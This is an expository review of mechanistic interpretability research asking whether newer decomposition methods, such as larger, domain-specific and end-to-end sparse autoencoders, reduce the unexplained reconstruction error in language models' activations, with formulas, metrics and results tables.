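# Whether newer decomposition methods shrink the unexplained residue of language models

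## What is the unexplained residue, and how is it measured?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers usually break a network's internal activity, or its weights, into simpler parts and describe what each part does. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, these decompositions have so far been incomplete. When researchers run a model using the reassembled parts, it predicts text worse than the original. The unexplained residue is the portion of a model's activations or behaviour that a given decomposition does not account for.

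Some researchers take the residue as a sign that part of a model's computation can't be broken down into simple parts. Others think the early methods were too crude and expect better ones to eliminate the residue. If this reductionist view is right, newer methods should leave less unexplained, and several now exist on which to test it.

### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position in the text, it keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back into it. After the last layer, the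 model turns the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-layer model for their tests in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Its residual stream holds 768 numbers at each position, each MLP has 3,072 neurons, and the vocabulary has 50,277 tokens.

The activations are the values these vectors take on a particular text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that govern how each layer transforms them, and training adjusts the weights to lower the next-token loss:

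$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(\text{token}_{t+1} \mid \text{tokens}_{1 \ldots t})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $T$ is the number of predictions. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so single neurons often can't serve as simple parts. A common explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "is written in French", and the network represents it as a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is the sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its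 direction.

When features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a readout of one feature picks up a little of the others. The features can still be recovered well if few are present at once. Suppose "French" and "mentions a dog" share a single number, with French pushing it up and dogs pushing it down. As long as French texts about dogs are rare, a positive value means French and a negative value means a dog. A readout that sets values of the wrong sign to zero recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare enough. Shi and colleagues point out that any purely linear readout, however, leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

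The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version like this:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

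The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes $z$, a list of latents that is usually far longer than $x$ itself. The ReLU function sets every negative value to zero. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

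The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is a penalty on the summed sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but allows more error. The penalty also shrinks latents that should be active, so even a correct direction comes back too weak. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents at each position. L0 is the average number of active latents per position.

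The residue at a given point in the model is what the reconstruction misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$. This residue has structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) split it into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it cannot, and found that the two behave differently.

### What the two sides claim

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the combination of two claims on philosophical grounds. The first is the strong linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent everything as directions. The second is that each direction has one meaning that a human can read. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of directions would describe the whole model. Smith does accept the weak linear representation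 hypothesis, which holds that networks represent some things as directions.

The argument rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule that is not written down in any part of it. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, the reasons for the preference may belong to the search as a whole rather than to any one part of it. There is also a regress, because if a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", someone still has to explain how the feature recognises Arabic. In a reply under the essay, Smith adds that strong versions of the hypothesis seem to predict a set of true features that a wide enough SAE would converge on, and that Smith knew of no evidence for such a set even in toy models. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote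 that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

Smith uses the chess example only to show that tacit computation is possible, and does not expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model. A tree search can also be broken down into simple steps, as its program shows, even though it has no direction for each reason. So the argument counts against dictionaries of activations, but much less against methods that try to decompose the computation itself. Smith's suggestion that circuits may come first, and that features may be a by-product of them, fits these methods rather well.

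Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a broader objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They class AI models with the brain and the weather, as complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions; forecasters, for example, do not predict rain by tracing molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest two possible causes for the trouble with SAEs. The network may spread some concepts too widely, or its operations may not rest on "a neat set of human-understandable concepts at all". They also argue that if a paragraph could explain the terabytes of weights in an advanced model, a far smaller model would presumably have been enough. Any short explanation will therefore omit the edge cases, which they think are often where the risks lie.

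That argument about size is separate from the claim that no simple parts exist. A model could be decomposed with no residue into more parts than anyone could understand. A method that shrinks the residue by increasing the number of parts would partly answer Smith, but it would hardly answer Hendrycks and Hiscott.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors from across the field, gives the fullest statement of the reductionist reply. It lists high reconstruction error first among the failings of sparse dictionaries. It also objects to a common workaround, the "error node", which researchers add to a circuit diagram to carry whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because such nodes contain "everything else", they explain nothing. But the review finds hope in the structure of the error, since a better method might catch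 misses that are not random. It calls for improved training or "entirely new methods of network decomposition". It also reports that the strong linear representation hypothesis is false for some models, which concedes a good deal to Smith.

One possible fault in the tools is that an activation dictionary is the wrong kind of object. Bushnaq gives a thought experiment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts. A model stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space, whose dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. Circuits that look up facts about elephants read the elephant direction, while circuits that deal with allergies read the furriness direction. Both sets of directions are real in the sense that the model uses them. But the animals alone already add up to the full activation vector, and so do the attributes alone, so a dictionary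 that used both sets at their true strengths would produce too large a sum. One commenter objected that the attributes are then the real units and the animals are just bundles of them. Bushnaq answered that a circuit that reads the elephant direction looks like a mess when described in attributes. On this view, the remedy is to decompose the weights into circuits first and find the features afterwards.

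Another interpretation is that the residue consists of ordinary features that the dictionary has missed. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah described an SAE that had found 13 million features in the company's model Claude. Some represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained, most of them very rare, and compared them to dark matter. Many may never be found unless the methods become far more efficient.

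Some researchers hold the reductionist view as a matter of principle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. Others treat the view as a bet, including Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI work on SAEs. In *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Gao defended the goal of full understanding while granting that it "might not even be possible". Gao says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can devise, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones. A commenter replied that AI systems inherit the detail of the world, and that a perfect answer about one would require proof that no hidden structure anywhere overturns it.

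Bushnaq and colleagues openly assume that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. They add in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

An unexplained residue can't by itself settle whether reductionism about language models is right, because a reductionist can always attribute it to the limits of current tools. How the residue changes from one method to the next is more informative, provided that researchers all measure the same thing.

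### The measures

The simplest measure looks only at activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the squared error by the error of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

A fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much that direction affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which one component of the vectors for various concepts carried a median of only 6 to 7% of their variance. Swapping that component for the matching component of another concept brought the other concept into the model's top five answers on 59% of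 trials, compared with 5% for swapping everything else. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with an FVU of 0.07 could therefore, in principle, miss the component that most affects the output.

To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers replace $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in the running model, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ with the original loss $L_{\text{orig}}$. The loss increase is $\Delta L = L_{\text{rec}} - L_{\text{orig}}$. Many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered, with $L_{\text{zero}}$ as the baseline. $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zero-ablation, which sets all the activations at that point to zero.

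$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}$$

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so two models can have the same average loss and still disagree about many tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full predictions. With $p(v)$ for the original model's probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ for the spliced model's, it is

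$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which researchers then average over positions. It is zero only where the two sets of predictions are identical. It does not travel well between models, however. A reply in Bushnaq's thread argues that the same divergence probably stands for far more damage in GPT-4 than in its small predecessor GPT-2, because a twentieth of GPT-4's circuits might still get the most common predictions roughly right.

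Gao and colleagues proposed to express the damage in training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The measure now has the name pretraining compute recovered. If $L(c)$ is the original model's loss when a share $c$ of its pretraining was complete, the score is the value of $c$ at which

$$L(c) = L_{\text{rec}}$$

The measures can diverge widely. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.2 when an SAE reconstruction replaces a layer's activations and to 8.0 when those activations are set to zero. The loss increase is 0.2, and loss recovered is $(8.0 - 3.2)/(8.0 - 3.0)$, or 96%. But if the model had a loss of 3.2 a tenth of the way through pretraining, pretraining compute recovered is only 10%.

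The 96% is high mostly because of the baseline. A loss of 8.0 means the model gives the right token a probability of about one in 3,000, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Some researchers instead use mean-ablation, which replaces the activations with their average and usually does less harm. If that gave a loss of 5.0 here, the same SAE would score 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that scores with different baselines are not comparable, and Bushnaq complains that papers do not always state which baseline they used.

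The gap is just as wide in real training runs. The table gives losses and compute shares from Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model, which had a final loss of 2.71. The right-hand column is calculated with the loss recovered formula, using a uniform guess over the vocabulary (a loss of about 10.8) as the baseline.

| Loss | Pretraining compute recovered | Loss recovered against a uniform guess |
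|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

Even a rise of a hundredth in the loss is equivalent to losing more than a sixth of the training compute. The loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a small rise undoes late gains that took a lot of compute.

The compute measure has weaknesses too. Gao and colleagues define it by the compute needed to train a model of comparable loss, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues read it off the original model's training curve, and the two methods can give different results. Comparing scores across models also assumes that their developers used compute about equally efficiently. A score of 10% doesn't mean that 10% of the computation has been explained. According to Bushnaq's posts, an SAE could miss half or even nine tenths of a model's features and raise the loss by only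 a fraction of a unit.

### The GPT-4 case

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through its layers, using 40 billion tokens. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss by zero-ablation. By the compute measure, however, GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in did only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

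Both numbers describe the same reconstruction, but the 98.2% appears only in a footnote. Bushnaq later wrote of knowing no better score in terms of compute, and guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%. Two years after that, Bushnaq and colleagues could find no other published work that reported the compute measure.

### Parts and layers

A residue of zero is easy to get by describing a model in terms of its own neurons, but that description explains nothing. An SAE gets closer to this case as its number of active latents (L0) approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector, so every figure for the residue has to be reported with its L0.

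L0 is not enough by itself, because an SAE can also reduce error by using a huge dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for each possible vector. Smith gives a milder example with coloured shapes. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe them, with two active at a time. A bigger dictionary can learn all nine combinations and need only one active latent. This improves L0, but the dictionary no longer represents colour and shape separately. Error falls fairly regularly as dictionaries grow, so a report of a smaller residue should also give the dictionary's size.

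Comparing methods also requires deciding what counts as one part, because some methods use parts that write to several layers at once and others use parts that belong to a single weight matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count in three ways: active parts per module of the model, active parts per MLP output they reconstruct, and the total number of parameters in the active parts. Other researchers prefer to count the bits needed to write down an explanation.

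The GPT-4 figure comes from an SAE at one point in the model, with every other layer intact. To follow a computation from input to output in terms of latents, researchers have to replace many layers at once, and each reconstruction then starts from activations that earlier ones have distorted. Bushnaq expected this to degrade performance further. A single-layer score is therefore an optimistic estimate of how much of the model's performance would remain if the same kind of dictionary replaced every layer.

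## How much do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and does size help?

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If Olah is right that SAEs still miss most of a model's features, adding latents should capture more of them and the error should keep falling.

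### The power law and its constant

To see how the error depends on size, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with many different numbers of latents. A pure power law would have been good news for reductionists. Each doubling of the dictionary would remove the same fraction of the error, which would eventually approach zero. But the fit improved substantially when they added a constant. For SAEs on GPT-4 with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active at each position, their curve is

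$$\text{FVU}(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k}\; n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} \;+\; e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The left-hand term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The right-hand term, which Gao and colleagues call the irreducible loss, does not contain $n$, so adding latents does not change it. Doubling $k$, the number of active latents, lowers it by about 6%. The formula holds only for small $k$.

The values below are calculated from this curve and are not measurements.

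| Latents in the dictionary | FVU with 32 active | FVU with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| No limit (the constant alone) | 20% | 18% |

Larger autoencoders therefore leave less unexplained. They also change the language model's behaviour less, since with L0 fixed, the KL divergence and the increase in loss both fall along with the squared error. But with 32 active latents, halving the left-hand term takes about 71 times as many latents, and at the rate Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-4, training the larger autoencoder to convergence takes about 16 times as many tokens. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

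Taken literally, the constant means that any dictionary, however large, leaves at least a fifth of the variance at this layer of GPT-4 unexplained when each activation is written as a sum of 32 directions. Gao and colleagues were not sure there should be a constant. They suggested that activations contain structure other than sparse features. The extreme case is unstructured noise, which has no recurring patterns for a dictionary to capture.

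Shi and colleagues describe a control experiment that supports this. On pure Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations, SAE error fell with an exponent of only about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on the real activations. At −0.04, halving the error takes about 33 million times as many latents. A component of the error that shrinks this slowly would look constant over any range of sizes that anyone could train.

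### Linear and nonlinear error

Gao and colleagues studied how large the error is, while *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels, Logan Smith and Max Tegmark, examines what it consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had already released SAEs for these models in two collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Gemma Scope is more useful for questions about size because it offers many widths and sparsity levels at a few layers.

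Engels and colleagues ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 positions of every passage, which SAEs find easier to reconstruct, and kept about 247,000 activation vectors. With 150,000 of these they fitted two linear regressions from the activation $x$, one to the squared length of the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ and one to the error vector itself:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left(a^{\top}x - \|e\|_2^2\right)^2, \qquad B^* = \arg\min_{B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|Bx - e\|_2^2$$

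They then tested both regressions on the remaining vectors. $R^2$, the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for, was between 70% and 95% for the squared length and between 15% and 72% for the vector, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE. If the errors were random, neither regression should have worked. Large SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as small ones.

The regression did more than correct the length of Gemma Scope's reconstructions. These are about 10% too short, so correcting length alone would give a score above zero, but the predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as $x$. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5. Shi and colleagues caution that the vector scores are averages over coordinates with different variances, so an average of 50% doesn't mean that half of the total error is predictable.

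The regression gives a way to divide the error in two:

$$e_{\text{lin}} = B^*x, \qquad e_{\text{non}} = e - B^*x$$

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{non}} = 1 - R^2\left(x,\; \hat{x} + B^*x\right)$$

The last quantity is the share of the variance that remains unexplained after the linear prediction is added to the SAE's reconstruction. A missing feature should appear mostly in the linear part. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for "French", and the French direction is nearly at right angles to everything the dictionary has learned. Projecting $x$ onto that direction, which is a linear operation, then gives almost exactly the missing piece.

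At layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger one, both near the middle, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided L0 stayed the same. Larger dictionaries reduced only the linear part of the error. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error. At the other four layers that Engels and colleagues examined, two in each model, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with dictionary size, although Gemma Scope has too few SAEs at those layers to be certain of this.

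For layer 20 of the larger model, with about 60 active latents, the fitted curve for the total error is $0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$. On this curve the FVU falls from 31% with 16,000 latents to 22% with a million, and levels off at 18.6%. The GPT-4 formula gives a constant of 18.9% for the same number of active latents. The close agreement may be luck, because the models, layers and types of SAE all differ. Still, an FVU of 20% to 30% with about 60 active parts at one layer is a rough benchmark for newer methods to beat, alongside the 10% of pretraining compute for GPT-4.

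### Is the split real?

A regression can split any error vector into linear and nonlinear parts, so Engels and colleagues checked whether the two parts behave differently. They took an SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left a larger fraction of variance unexplained (0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part). Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability, measured by how well Llama 3.1 70B could predict their activity from a written description.

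The difference is in the expected direction but modest. The SAE for the linear error also left more than half the variance unexplained, which is a poor result if that error consists mainly of ordinary features that don't yet have a latent. Another test showed a clearer difference. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, its squared length should be predictable from the activation, and it was much more predictable for the linear error than for the nonlinear error.

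When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size, perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions.

To explain these results, they propose that the SAE's error has three ingredients:

$$e = \text{missing features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}$$

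The dense component is structure in the activations that no small set of directions can capture. Introduced error arises when the SAE gets the strength or direction of a feature slightly wrong. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear part of the error is mostly missing features and the dense component, and that the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

They tested the method on data where they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations, hid some of the latents, and added noise either to the input, to imitate a dense component, or to the output, to imitate introduced error. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But the method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE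 reconstructions.

If the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error, a persistent residue is evidence of the SAE's limits, and the language model may still have simple parts.

### Two attempted cures

An SAE's encoder selects the active latents in a single step, and its selection may be poor. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower search that greedily builds a reconstruction of each activation. They kept the dictionary and the allowed number of active latents the same. The total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Better selection mostly fixed easy mistakes, such as latents that were too weak. If the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, most of it must come from outside the encoder, perhaps from the directions in the dictionary.

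The other attempt used SAEs for earlier parts of the model. The residual stream at a given layer is the sum of the previous layer's stream and the outputs of the attention and MLP components in between, so SAEs for those components might have captured something that the later layer's SAE missed. Linear predictions from their reconstructions accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20, and for 6% to 10% of the total error. The later SAE's own reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may mislead, because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction.

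Neither attempt came close to removing the residue. But the gain from earlier components is encouraging for methods that span several layers, because it means that earlier components explain some of what looks unexplained at one layer. Engels and colleagues concluded that there was room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger".

### Does the constant mark a limit?

The constant can't be a strict limit, because an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly. It describes only the range of sizes in which people have trained SAEs. Shi and colleagues also point out that the constant is extrapolated from one kind of dictionary, and that nobody has proved that the error is irreducible for every method.

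A dictionary with a latent for every activation is a lookup table and explains nothing. A larger dictionary therefore helps only if the error falls while the dictionary is still small enough to be an explanation. On GPT-4 and the middle layers of Gemma the error falls slowly, which gives little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to every layer of the two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. Extra width helped least in the middle and final layers. Among layers after the first few, it helped most at around five sixths of the depth, where the exponent was within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value. Gao and colleagues may therefore have chosen one of the more favourable layers for testing whether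 size helps.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences to curvature. The activations at a layer lie roughly on a surface, and the few latents active at any one point span a flat patch. The more the surface curves, the larger the gap between it and the patch. In the larger model, a single measure of curvature predicted 87% of the variation in the exponent across layers when they held out each layer in turn.

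The layers of a real model differ in many ways at once, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and number of dimensions they could vary separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell as the SAEs got wider, while curvature mostly determined how much error remained in the widest SAE. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat surfaces almost without error.

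This is a reasonable account of why width helps so little, but it doesn't show that error can't fall below the constant. More latents can always cover a curve with shorter straight pieces, and Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone doesn't imply an error that remains at infinite width. Curvature could still make extra latents inefficient. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how a growing dictionary might use most of its extra latents on one common curved feature, but leaves open whether real SAEs do so. Zaher and colleagues also limit their claim, using "wall" to mean error that extra width reduces only slowly at trainable sizes. Only six of the 68 layers had enough different widths to fit a constant, and the SAEs in Gemma Scope did not all have the same training budget.

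### Training on narrower text

A dictionary of fixed size might also do better if it covered a narrower range of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models using only medical text. The dataset had about 195,000 exam questions and similar items, or about 50 million tokens. Across the whole range of L0, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text. They also recovered more of the loss.

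This is probably because general SAEs use much of their capacity on patterns that are common in all kinds of text, which leaves little for any one subject. On medical text, the Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues list include one for the word "often" and one for the articles "a" and "an". The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the inner ear.

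O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the regressions of Engels and colleagues. The medical SAEs had a smaller error that was harder to predict linearly, so a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the idea that the linear part consists largely of missing features, as Olah's dark matter comparison would also suggest. Training on a narrower domain captures many of those features without a larger dictionary.

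O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that medical SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features the domain requires. The remaining nonlinear error is hard to reconcile with this conclusion, unless none of it comes from features. They also put every item into a uniform format so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for the structure of the text. Some of the gain may therefore come from the more predictable layout rather than from limiting the SAEs to medicine. A medical dictionary also describes a model only while it processes medical text, so a full account would need many such dictionaries and a way to join them. Together, these could have more parts than one large general dictionary.

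### How much the residue matters to the model

Variance can be a poor guide to importance, so the residue might contain more or less of what the model uses than its size suggests. An early result suggested that it contains more. Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, compared SAE reconstructions of GPT-2 small's activations with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more than the random points did. SAEs seemed to make systematic errors where errors do the most harm, and Gurnee called these errors pathological.

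*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that the comparison was not quite fair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A step in a completely random direction goes mostly in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model reacts little to it. Earlier work by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had tried to correct for this by stepping from the original activation towards another one. But that step partly subtracts the original activation, which is disruptive in itself, so this baseline overstated the model's reaction.

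Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two unrelated activations as the direction of the step. They tried both real activations and artificial ones with the same mean and covariance. Against either baseline, most of the excess damage disappeared. At layer 6 the SAE errors did about as much damage as the new random steps, though the match varied considerably from layer to layer. Engels and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they summarise it as showing that the effect disappears.

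*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024), which Heimersheim co-authored, also found GPT-2 more sensitive to steps towards real activations than to random ones. The experiments count against SAEs in another way, because artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lacked the plateau that surrounds real ones, within which small changes barely affect the output. Real activations therefore have structure that a loose collection of latents does not reproduce.

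After the correction, SAE errors look roughly as harmful as any realistic disturbance of the same size. This agrees with the finding that each part of the error affects the loss in proportion to its size. It also removes one reason to think that SAEs specifically miss what matters most. However, squared error still gives no extra weight to what matters most, which is one reason to train dictionaries on the model's output instead.

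An average disturbance can still badly damage a model's performance when it covers a fifth of the variance at many layers. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE latents for tasks such as subject-verb agreement, and included error nodes for what the SAEs missed. In Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance on the agreement tasks, whereas a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But Shi and colleagues report that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were also smaller, and scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance on the task.

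The disruption means that the readable part of the circuit could not perform the task without the unreadable part, but it does not show what the error nodes contain. Missing features, dense structure and the SAE's own mistakes would all have this effect, and removing errors at one layer also distorts the input to the next. Researchers still work around the problem in the same way. For its circuits in the smaller Gemma 2 model, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses 425,984 latents from SAEs at all 26 layers, each with an L0 of about 100. At every layer, it adds the SAE's error back into the residual stream.

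## Does training a dictionary on the model's output close the gap?

Squared error gives no extra weight to the directions that affect a model's output, so minimising it is not the same as preserving the model's behaviour. Suppose the activations at a layer have two independent components. The first has a variance of 100 but has no effect on later layers. The second has a variance of 1 and determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". A dictionary that drops only the second component has an FVU of 1%, but the model can no longer choose correctly between "is" and "are", whereas dropping only the first gives an FVU of 99% and leaves the output unchanged.

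For a small error $e$, the change in the model's predictions is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} F e$$

where the matrix $F$ records how strongly the output probabilities respond to a shift in each direction. Ordinary training minimises $e^{\top}e$ instead, as if the model were equally sensitive to everything.

The two goals conflict only when a dictionary can't capture everything. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that if activations contained only a small, finite set of features, an SAE that minimised squared error would find them all, including the important ones. In practice an SAE has to leave some out, and squared error is a poor way to choose which. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary training neglects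 features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output.

### Three training losses

Braun and colleagues compared three losses for training an SAE at layer $l$ of a model with $N$ layers. Here $a^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation there when the SAE's reconstruction replaces $a^{(l)}$, and $z$ is the list of latents. The first loss, which they call local, is the usual squared error plus a sparsity penalty, $\|a^{(l)} - \hat{a}^{(l)}\|_2^2 + \phi\,\|z\|_1$.

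The end-to-end loss drops the reconstruction error. The reconstruction passes through the rest of the model, whose weights stay frozen, and training penalises the KL divergence between the resulting predictions $\hat{y}$ and the original predictions $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1$$

This loss puts no constraint on what happens between the SAE and the output. The reconstruction could, for example, exploit a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a version that also penalises differences from the original activations at all the layers after the SAE:

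$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{N-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1}\|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

The "ds" stands for downstream. The coefficient $\phi$ controls sparsity, and $\beta$ controls the weight given to matching later activations. The sum starts at $l+1$, so the SAE can still omit parts of the activation at its own layer, provided that the activations in later layers stay close to their original values.

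### The results on GPT-2 small

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 46,080 latents each and about 410 million tokens of web text. The table compares three SAEs from layer 6, about halfway through the model, that raise the loss by similar amounts. Without an SAE, the model's loss was 3.139.

| | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end plus downstream |
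|---|---|---|---|
| Loss increase | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |
| Active latents per position (L0) | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Latents that ever activate | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Average length of reconstruction, relative to the original | 92% | 31% | 56% |
| Training time | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |

The end-to-end SAE needed about 40% as many active latents as the local one for the same loss. With the same number of active latents, at least between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions increased the loss by less than 45% as much as the local SAE did. The results at layers 2 and 10 were similar. Most of the design choices had been tuned for local SAEs, which makes this a fairly demanding test for the end-to-end ones.

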